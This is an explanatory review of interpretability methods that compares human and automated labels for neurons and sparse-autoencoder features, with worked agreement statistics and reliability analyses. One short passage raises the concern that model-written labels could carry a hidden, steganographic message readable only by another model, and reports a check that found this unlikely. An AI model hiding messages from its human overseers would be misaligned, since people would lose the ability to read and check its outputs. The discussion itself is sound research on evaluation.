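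An automated comparison that the group ran beforehand complicates this explanation, because a method that covers a neuron's whole range did poorly. Clustered Compositional Explanations divides the range into five bands and describes each one separately, but it reached a correlation of only 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.06 on ViT-B/16. Linear Explanations reached 0.38 and 0.35 when it could use several concepts. The group suspects that Clustered Compositional Explanations scored lower because its vocabulary had too few animal species, which matter a great deal in these models.

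All the single-concept labels had low correlations. Rater error explains some of this, but even when SigLIP replaced the human raters, the best single-concept labels scored only 0.24 and 0.30. A yes-or-no concept also can't capture differences in activation among the images that contain it, so even a good label will usually score below 1. Several ViT-B/16 neurons still scored above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. The researchers found no such clear cases in ResNet-50, where one neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates. Allowing several concepts raised Linear Explanations' automated score on ResNet-50 from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that many of these neurons respond to too many different things for any single short label to describe.

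Sparse autoencoder features may be easier to label than neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues expect highly activating examples to describe these features better, because each feature tends to respond to fewer unrelated things. They did not test this, and their study covered only late layers of two image models. Their raters also lacked specialist knowledge, which may have favoured simple labels over accurate technical ones.

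Labels that fit the whole range of activations also seem somewhat more useful. One test used each method's labels to find ResNet-50 neurons that could recognise categories from other datasets, choosing the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the neurons chosen with Linear Explanations averaged 0.79 for ten everyday categories such as animals and vehicles, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. For types of place, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly tied at 0.73, and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.69.

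## How far raters agree with one another

Oikarinen and colleagues collected several ratings for each image because a single crowdworker was often wrong. But people who write feature labels often work alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have chosen the same label. Studies that do measure agreement have found anything from close agreement to no more than chance would produce. The raters in these studies did quite different tasks, and the choice of statistic can affect the measured agreement almost as much as the raters do.

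### Removing the agreement that luck would produce

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high for a bad reason, since two people who say "yes" to nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if they never look at the examples. Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement, *Pₒ*, with the agreement *Pₑ* that the raters would reach if they answered at random but kept their usual rates of "yes" and "no":

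$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance, they would both pass 81% of the items and both fail 1%, so *Pₑ* is 82% and the corrected figure is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

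Cohen's kappa calculates *Pₑ* from how often each rater gives each answer. Scott's pi pools the two raters' answers, so it suits data that don't record who gave which answer. Fleiss' kappa extends pi to more than two raters.

The counts that Bolukbasi and colleagues published for BERT allow a worked example. Two annotators had looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. For the random directions, both said yes to 27 of the 33 sets and they disagreed about the other six. That makes 60 yeses in 66 judgments, a rate of 0.909, so

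$$P_o = \frac{27}{33} = 0.818, \qquad P_e = 0.909^2 + 0.091^2 = 0.835$$

$$\pi = \frac{0.818 - 0.835}{1 - 0.835} \approx -0.10$$

| Source of the sentences | Raw agreement | Expected by luck | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 92% | 73% | 0.70 |
| Random directions | 82% | 83% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 62% | 56% | 0.14 |

Chance-corrected measures of agreement such as pi depend on the mix of cases as well as on the raters. Pi measures how consistently raters separate sets with a pattern from sets without one, and if nearly every set has a pattern, there is very little to separate. The −0.10 for the random directions therefore doesn't mean that the annotators judged them badly. Over all 87 sets, which include plenty of both kinds, pi is 0.48.

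These samples are also tiny, so the ordering in the table is suggestive at best. If one annotator had said no instead of yes to one of the six disputed random directions, pi for random directions would have been 0.20 instead of −0.10. A single changed answer about a neuron could have lowered pi for neurons from 0.70 to 0.50.

When one answer is rare, raw agreement is often high while corrected agreement is low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four text-labelling studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In all four, raw agreement was above 85% and corrected agreement was below 0.45.

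Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula but sets *Pₑ* to 2*q*(1 − *q*) when there are two possible answers, where *q* is the share of yeses. This makes expected agreement small when one answer dominates. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators said yes to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their answers had a kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846. For BERT's random directions, AC1 is 0.78. Both statistics are valid, but they rest on different assumptions about whether a long run of shared yeses reflects judgment or habit, so a study should publish its counts and let readers calculate both.

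Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For yes-or-no answers, the definition in *RedactionBench* (2026) amounts to comparing pairs of ratings. The observed disagreement, *Dₒ*, is the share of pairs that differ when both ratings are of the same item, with more weight for items that have more ratings. The expected disagreement, *Dₑ*, is the share that differ among all possible pairs of ratings, whichever items they belong to. For BERT's random directions, the two ratings differ on 6 of the 33 sets, and the 60 yeses and 6 noes can form 360 differing pairs out of 2,145:

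$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{6/33}{360/2145} \approx -0.08$$

On the three sets of BERT counts, alpha is 0.71, −0.08 and 0.15, almost the same as pi. Its main advantage is that researchers can adapt it to ordered scales, so that a 1 against a 5 counts as a much worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the conventional thresholds for alpha as 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones.

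For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator covers raters who are generally stricter or more generous than others. If *k* people rate every item and the researchers average their scores, the reliability of the average is

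$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Averaging several raters' grades can give reliable results even when single raters are unreliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one annotator's grades had an alpha of 0.571, below the usual threshold, but the panel averages reached 0.802. The Spearman-Brown formula gives about the same figure for a panel of three.

### Labels in people's own words

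*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, an automated labelling method trained on human descriptions. Crowdworkers described about 20,000 neurons from seven image models, with three people describing each neuron. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated the neuron most strongly, with the most active regions highlighted, and summarised those regions in one sentence. Workers first had to pass a short test. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents.

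People's labels agree closely for some of the published examples and less closely for others. Three people described one neuron as responding to the legs of animals, the legs of birds and animals, and the upper part of animal legs. For another neuron, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row", and a description of lines radiating from a centre. The labels for a third neuron were "long, thin objects", "chains, poles and animals" and "brown snakes".

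The paper measures agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are. The averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven models. These figures shouldn't be read as kappas, because BERTScore doesn't correct for how often raters would agree by chance. The natural baseline would be the average score for descriptions of two different neurons. If that were 0.15, for example, the raters would have agreed on very little.

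Raters are less likely to agree by chance when they write their own labels than when they answer yes or no, because they have so many labels to choose from. The difficulty is deciding when two labels match. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which introduced the Describe-and-Dissect method, found the human-written MILAN descriptions too noisy to serve as a standard. Scoring new descriptions by their closeness to these favored the most generic one, which was fairly close to whatever anyone had written, so a vague label could outscore an accurate one.

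A better way to compare two labels would be to have a third person mark which of 100 new images each one fits, then compare the two sets of marks. "Long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" would both fit a picture of a brown snake, but only the first would fit a picture of a rope. The two labels about animal legs would fit nearly the same images, despite their different wording.

In the study by Geva and colleagues, only one graduate student examined each neuron, so agreement between raters can't be calculated. The lack of a second rater matters more for how the students classified the patterns than for how they labeled them. They classified each pattern as "shallow", such as a repeated word, or "semantic", such as a shared topic, and shallow patterns dominated the lower nine of the model's 16 layers. The distinction isn't sharp. For example, one neuron responded to military passages ending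 in "base" or "bases", and its pattern counted as both.

Geva and colleagues also supported the broad difference between layers with a test that needed no annotators. They removed the last token from the top 50 examples for each of 1,600 neurons. This changed the activation less in the upper layers, as expected if neurons there depend less on particular words. The evidence for the difference between layers therefore goes beyond the students' judgment, but the individual labels still depend on that judgment alone.

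### Whether a feature is interpretable at all

Two studies from Google DeepMind asked raters for a simpler verdict. In the first, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a new kind of SAE with the standard kind. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. They decided whether the feature had an explanation, particularly for its strongest examples, wrote it down if so, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable. They saw the features in random order without knowing which SAE or layer each came from. (A debugging problem meant that they rated one group of SAEs separately, so for that group they knew which part of the model they were looking at.)

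A follow-up, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), compared three SAE designs. Five raters each judged one feature per SAE across 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in all. They saw examples from the whole activation range.

Blinding kept the raters from favouring the new designs. But the first study gave each feature to only one rater, and the second apparently did too, so neither study could show whether two people would have given the same verdict. The first study compared each rater's verdicts on the new SAEs with the same rater's verdicts on the standard ones, which cancels out differences in strictness between raters but not a single rater's inconsistency, such as saying "yes" to a feature on Monday and "maybe" on Tuesday.

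Inconsistent ratings make real differences harder to find. If only half the variation in ratings comes from real differences between features, a study needs twice as many ratings to detect a given gap. The new SAEs in the first study scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26, and the designs in the second study had similar ratings. Some of the uncertainty in these results comes from the features and some from the raters, in unknown proportions. Having all five raters judge the same 20 features would have taken 100 ratings and given at least a rough estimate of those proportions.

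### Judging descriptions that someone else wrote

Raters agreed most closely in a study where they judged finished descriptions. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that describes what activates an SAE feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the descriptions of 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the automated scores. Their five-point ratings of how plausible the connection was had a weighted kappa of 0.841 and were within one point of each other 92.5% of the time.

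The researchers also classified the connection between what activates each feature and what it promotes as same concept, different concepts, or no supported connection. According to Liu and colleagues, a feature that activates on building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" has the same concept on both sides, while one that activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" links two different concepts. The two raters agreed on this classification for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576.

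That kappa implies that the two raters would have agreed about 29% of the time by chance. If they had used the three categories at the same rates, they would have agreed by chance at least a third of the time, so they must have used the categories at different rates. Some of their disagreement was therefore probably about where one category ends and the next begins, which clearer definitions might fix.

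The agreement score of 0.841 may be higher than a random sample of features would give. The researchers deliberately chose features with low, middling and high automated scores, and it is easier to agree about a varied set. When the researchers reduced the plausibility ratings to pass or fail, the raters agreed on 92.5% of features, and kappa was 0.826. If 90% of each rater's verdicts had been passes, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.58. Both raters also saw a proposed explanation, which could have drawn them towards the same view. The reported agreement covers only plausibility and the type of connection. It leaves out the raters' judgements of how well each description fitted the feature's inputs, which are the closest thing in the study to checking an ordinary label.

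In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) found that raters agreed little more than they would by chance. They built two systems that answer questions about the parts of an image model, and nine people rated each system's explanations on seven five-point scales, including correctness, usefulness and coherence. For the first system, alpha averaged 0.021 and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.066. Yet two raters' scores were within one point of each other 78.4% of the time, which the paper describes as strong practical agreement.

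Agreement between the raters is not strong. They gave identical scores 32.1% of the time and came within one point of each other 78.4% of the time. Raters who ignored the explanations and gave a 3, 4 or 5 at random, with probabilities of 25%, 40% and 35%, would have agreed more often, with rates of 34.5% and 82.5%.

Chouman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in expertise, since experts gave lower scores than beginners. The average gap was 0.41 points for one system and 0.65 for the other. The squares of these gaps are 0.17 and 0.42, but the average squared difference between two raters was at least 1.3 for both systems. Experts' stricter scoring therefore explains only a minority of the disagreement, even between a beginner and an expert. The explanations may have been about equally good, which would leave few differences in quality for raters to agree on, as with BERT's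 random directions. A study with an ICC of 0.066 would need 57 raters per explanation to reach a reliability of 0.80, according to the averaging formula.

These results don't show that people would disagree about what a feature responds to, because the raters in this study judged a system's prose and did not work from a feature's activating examples. The two studies of finished descriptions are too different to average, and neither measures how well people agree when they label the same SAE features from scratch.

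### One label for many features

Raters can also agree by being vague. If two raters label every feature related to plurals "plural nouns", they will often agree, but readers can't tell from the label which feature they meant. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* measures this loss for the 722 expert-labelled features it reanalyses. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from two models and 18 layers. The average label covers about three features, but most features carry one of the popular labels, so a feature picked at random shares its label with at least 20 others on average.

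The calculation uses bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. Someone who has read a label that covers *n* features still needs log₂ *n* bits, which is zero for a unique label and 6.66 for "plural nouns". Averaged over all *N* features, the labels supply

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65 \text{ bits}$$

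where *n_a* is the number of features with label *a*. That is 70% of what a reader would need, and "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

The figure probably makes the labels look better than they are, because it treats any difference in wording as a difference in meaning. It counts "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as separate labels, and does the same with "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms". However, this collection is unusual because nearly all its most common labels concern singulars, plurals or gender. A random sample of 722 features from a dictionary would probably cover more subjects and share fewer labels.

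Ordinary scoring can't detect the problem, since it only checks whether a label predicts the activations of one feature. The paper proposes a *discrimination score* instead. For feature *f*, the researcher finds the *k* other features that activate on the most similar sets of texts. For each of these neighbours, *g*, the researcher picks one text that activates *f* but not *g* (*t*⁺) and another that activates *g* but not *f* (*t*⁻). A judge who has only the label for *f* estimates how likely each text is to activate it. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives *t*⁺ the higher estimate:

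$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour to plural nouns in scientific writing. A judge can't use the label "plural nouns" to choose between their texts, so the score will be around 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score much higher. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much work as an ordinary score. The paper proposes the test but doesn't try it.

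A less laborious alternative in the same paper divides a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, which seems far too harsh for a label that may be true of all 101 features. The penalty would also be easy to evade, because slightly rewording each label would remove it without adding information.

A label shared by several features is not necessarily an error. The paper accepts that a network may represent one concept at several layers, in which case the repeated label reveals something about the network, and it leaves separating harmless from harmful repeats to later work. Some of the 101 "plural nouns" features are probably harmless repeats, given how many layers they span. If two features have the same function, no accurate label could raise the discrimination score much above 0.5, so a low score may reflect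 the features rather than the label.

A category name is enough for counting the features related to plurals, but not for choosing which one to switch off. The original annotators seem to have known that their labels left things out. They added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of those notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Keeping the notes with the labels would recover some of the missing information.

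### Agreement on a wrong label

Raters who have seen the same unrepresentative examples can agree on a wrong label. For example, two people who read only Quora questions might have agreed on the label "song titles" for BERT's neuron 221.

Suppose that the top examples are misleading for 30% of features, and that every rater writes the same wrong label for those. For the other 70%, each rater independently gets the label right 95% of the time. Two raters will agree on about 93% of the features, but each will label only about 67% correctly. Adding more raters and taking a majority vote can raise accuracy to 70% at most, because voting can remove independent mistakes but not the ones that all raters share.

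The intraclass correlation has the same blind spot. Say that raters score how well a label fits each feature, and that their scores vary for four reasons: real differences between features (variance 4), the luck of which examples the researcher happened to pick (3), the strictness of the rater (1) and random error (2). If all the raters see the same examples, the luck of the examples looks just like a real difference between features:

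$$\text{ICC}_{\text{same examples}} = \frac{4 + 3}{10} = 0.7, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{separate examples}} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

The first figure would pass the usual threshold for tentative conclusions, even though less than half of the variation is related to the features.

Researchers could measure the second figure by giving each rater a separate random sample from the feature's activation range, or examples from a different collection of text. Agreement would probably fall, but any that remained would be much better evidence about the feature. Researchers could also use the disagreements to identify which labels depended on the examples.

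## Human labels compared with automated labels and scores

Language models can now label every feature in a dictionary and score each label automatically. One model can apply the same standard to millions of features, without the fatigue that affects human labellers. But models usually work from the same examples a person would, the ones that activate the feature most strongly, so they can make the same mistakes. A high automated score does not rule those mistakes out. In one test of 300 top-scoring labels, the labelled concept was absent from about half of the inputs that activated the neuron.

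### How GPT-4 labelled GPT-2

Most automated labelling is based on a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. They ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read these excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside every token, and wrote a short label.

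A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some text, without seeing the real activations. The label's *simulation score* is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Here is an invented example with five words and two candidate labels:

| | We | crossed | the | Golden | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
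| Predicted from "Golden Gate Bridge" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Predicted from "verbs of movement" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Oikarinen and colleagues scored image labels in the same way, but used the presence of the concept instead of a predicted activation. The correlation is 0.91 for "Golden Gate Bridge" and −0.48 for "verbs of movement". Halving all the predictions would not change either score, because correlation does not depend on scale. The score tests whether a reader of the label can tell where the neuron is more active, but not how active it is.

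The researchers pooled tokens from ten texts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain this choice in their university class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, *ablation scoring*. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much the output changes. The comparison is with replacing every activation by the neuron's average:

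$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the average activation}}$$

A label that allowed perfect predictions would score 1, and one that was no more useful than the average would score 0. This score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. The average score in layer 10 of the model's 48 layers was 0.147.

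### Whose labels were better

In 2023, people's labels were better. Contractors wrote labels for comparison, and OpenAI concluded that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans did.

That comparison depends on the score, and a label could in principle score well even if only another language model can use it. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern steganography, meaning a hidden message. To check for it, Bills and colleagues tested whether people also preferred the higher-scoring labels. They did, which makes a hidden message unlikely. Their preference is weaker evidence that the labels are true, because anyone who compares two labels against a neuron's strongest examples will prefer the one that fits those examples better, whatever the neuron does elsewhere.

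Labels that people rate highly can also get low simulation scores. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the authors rated labels from 1 to 5 while looking at each neuron's activations on a website, without knowing which of five prompts had produced each label. GPT-4's labels received average ratings of 4.27 to 4.40, but their simulation scores on the same kind of neuron averaged only about 0.22. The simulator was a version of GPT-3.5, and a stronger one might have given higher scores.

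With the original prompt, raters gave labels by GPT-4 an average of 4.37 and labels by the weaker GPT-3.5 an average of 3.49, but the labels' simulation scores were nearly the same, at 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. (The two sets of neurons were not identical, though the researchers selected both in the same way.) The simulator may have been too weak to use the better labels. Or the raters may have rewarded labels that were well written and fitted the strongest examples but did not predict much else.

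In later comparisons, labels written by models scored about as well as human labels or slightly better. Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, whose labels for features of BERT outscored human labels. However, SASC's score favours its own labels. A language model writes text from each label, and the score depends on how strongly that text activates the feature, so a label that works well as a writing prompt has an advantage over one that a person wrote for other people.

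### Detection, fuzzing and easy negatives

Simulation is expensive because the model must make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler tests in which a model only answers yes or no. In *detection*, it reads a label and five short texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each text has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Their main tests used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each decile, and 100 texts that did not activate it, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

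The tests measure different things. The label "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Its feature was active on the word "is" in certain sentences. In fuzzing, a model given a text with "is" marked could accept it as a linking verb. The label was useless for picking out whole texts in detection, because nearly every English text contains a linking verb. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it was easy to recognise a web address but hard to guess which part of it would activate the feature.

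To see which test came closest to human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 texts in total, on a four-point scale. The correlations with these ratings were moderate at best, at 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The human ratings are also limited, because people rated only how well a label fitted the text they were shown, which would not expose a label that also fits many texts that don't activate the feature.

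Detection can catch such labels only if some of its inactive texts, which make up half the total, match the label. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose someone labels it "the word 'stop'", that one text in 500 contains the word, and that the feature is active in a tenth of those. The label's sensitivity is then only 10%. A random sample of 100 inactive texts will usually contain no "stop", so a model using this label will classify almost every text correctly, and the label will score about 0.999. If all the inactive texts contained "stop", the same label would score 0.5.

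Simulation has the same weakness. EleutherAI points out that a simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. This fits Oikarinen and colleagues' finding that correlation on a mixture of highly activating and random inputs often fails to detect labels that are too broad.

Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the inactive texts from features with similar directions, as the discrimination score does. They note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data and that the problem will grow as dictionaries get larger and features become more specific.

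### Three hundred high-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable labels with high simulation scores are. They randomly sampled 300 labels from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, about the top 0.6% of the model's neurons.

To measure each label's sensitivity, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and write a sentence with each, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure specificity, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the active words fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

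Average sensitivity was 0.64 and average specificity was 0.50 (the paper calls these precision and recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Randomly assigned labels from other neurons scored zero on the combined measure, so the real labels carried information. But half of the inputs that activated these neurons did not fit their labels, which were supposedly among the best in the model.

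The researchers counted any activation above zero. A higher threshold would probably have raised specificity, if the weakest activations mean little, and lowered sensitivity, because a faint response to "Wednesday" would no longer have counted as a success.

Among the 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. Still, within this range, a label that scored 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one that scored 0.82.

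Huang and colleagues show how a label that is half wrong can get a perfect score. Take a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring texts are five with strong activations, all of which contain "2000", and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions "2001", the chance that any of the random five does is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

In the other 99.5% of cases, nothing in the test can reveal the mistake.

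The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled "years", they could use a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a run on a different input and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that input. The neurons had little or no such effect.

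That result is strong evidence against editing a model by changing one labelled neuron, but weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions of what activates the neurons, because each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons and others may carry the same information. Paulo and colleagues found a related mismatch in a sparse autoencoder, where one feature made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Across the features they tested, lower fuzzing scores correlated weakly with effects that were easier to describe.

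### Scores for untrained networks

A label that predicts a feature well may still reveal nothing about what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, across many model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many of these settings, the automated interpretability scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for trained models.

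Paulo and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar-sounding control, in which they applied an untrained sparse autoencoder to a trained model. Its features had median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, against about 0.75 for trained autoencoders and 0.51 for randomly assigned labels. Automated scores can therefore distinguish an untrained autoencoder from a trained one, but they often fail to distinguish a scrambled network from a trained one. This is because single-word features such as "span" are still present after scrambling, and their high scores are correct.

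Searching among directions can also raise the score. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted each direction to fit its label, then wrote a new label for the adjusted direction. The average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The directions may be real features that superposition had hidden from a neuron-by-neuron search, or they may just suit the test. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

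Human raters would not necessarily do better than automated methods. They found patterns in random directions in BERT as often as in its neurons, and nobody has asked them to label features from trained and untrained networks without telling them which is which. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including random networks in evaluations, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

### Redrawing the examples

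Automated scores that measure a property of a feature should stay roughly the same when the experimenter chooses different but equally reasonable examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation of the resulting scores. The table gives the results for Pythia.

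| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples shown to the labelling model | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

To redraw the examples, the researchers picked ten texts at random from the feature's top 100 and had the model write a new label, repeating this five times per feature. Although all the texts were strong examples, a feature's simulation score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. Except with fuzzing, paraphrasing the label barely affected which features scored well, so the scoring model was responding to meaning and not just to wording. However, the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may make the scores look more stable than they are. Simulation score results for Apertus were similar, at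 −0.05 for redrawn examples and 0.93 for paraphrases.

The simulation figures may not apply to the 2023 method. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt calls for a single number per text. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, each correlation is calculated from far fewer numbers and will be noisier.

By the formula for averaged ratings, averaging over about 19 draws would raise the reliability of detection scores from 0.18 to 0.80. Averaging would not help simulation scores, because their reliability is zero.

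Low reliability has little effect on averages over hundreds of features, which were fairly steady in this study, but it matters for choosing individual features. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another draw no more than two random lists would. With about 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so a researcher who selects the ten "most interpretable" features for further study is choosing almost at random.

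The instability also affects claims that one type of sparse autoencoder is more interpretable than another. For simulation scores on Pythia, 59% of the variation came from which examples were sampled, and less than 7% came from the choice among three autoencoder designs. The largest share for design on any measure was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus, where the choice of dataset accounted for 50%. Some of the dataset effect may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text datasets.

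Comparing the labels would not reveal the problem, because standard measures of text similarity stayed high across all conditions even when the scores changed a great deal. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest scoring every feature on several draws before interpreting any difference, and reporting how closely the scores agree across draws.

### When 97% of answers match

In *C²R*, a paper about a new way of training sparse autoencoders, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acting as judge gives the answers a careful person would give. For each of 30 features, three annotators each studied 15 activating texts, wrote their own label, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. GPT-5-mini made predictions for the same new texts using model-written labels. On average, 97.3% of its answers matched a given annotator's, but the correlation between human and model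 scores for the features was only 0.74.

The two figures are compatible because they compare different things. The three annotators each gave 450 answers and disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 10, 15 and 11 of them. A feature's score is the share of its 15 answers that were correct, so each disagreement moves one score by 1/15, or 0.067. This is a small shift on a scale from 0 to 1, but most features had scores so close together near the top that one answer can move a feature past many others. The paper's averages for four of its five autoencoder designs lie between 0.91 and 0.92.

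The effect of the spread is easy to calculate. Suppose 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features, half of them raising the human score and half lowering it. The average squared difference between the human and model scores is

$$\frac{12}{30} \times \left(\frac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.0018$$

If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation, *σ*, the correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{0.0018}{2\sigma^2}$$

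The correlation is 0.75 when the standard deviation across features is 0.06 (slightly less than one answer in 15) and 0.98 when it is 0.2. The judge makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but they have little effect on the correlation in the second because the features differ more.

The individual results fit this explanation. The annotator with the most matching answers (97.8%) had a correlation of 0.74, while another with slightly fewer (97.6%) had 0.86. With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87, so the differences between annotators may be due to chance.

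GPT-5-mini therefore looks good enough to separate features that have a clear label from those that don't, but it is a poor guide to which of two clear features is clearer. It may also be too imprecise to compare autoencoder designs that are nearly equal. Jin and colleagues' design scored 0.9239 and the standard one 0.9208, a difference of three answers in 1,000, while the judge and the annotators disagreed on 27 in 1,000. These disagreements could cancel out over many features, but only if they are equally common for both designs. Jin and colleagues claim only that their method does not harm interpretability, and the scores support that. Switching to GPT-5 as the judge changed every average by less than 0.01.

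The match rate also depends on how hard the questions were. In the printed example, the feature responds to round shapes, and most of the new texts are about unrelated things such as Facebook or financial trading. A person and a model will agree that these texts are not about round shapes, and they would still agree if the feature responded only to round holes. Agreement on harder texts would be more informative and probably lower. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, which includes weak activations, the correlation between Claude's scores and people's was 0.85, but the features in that task varied widely in difficulty.

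### What automation fixes and what it keeps

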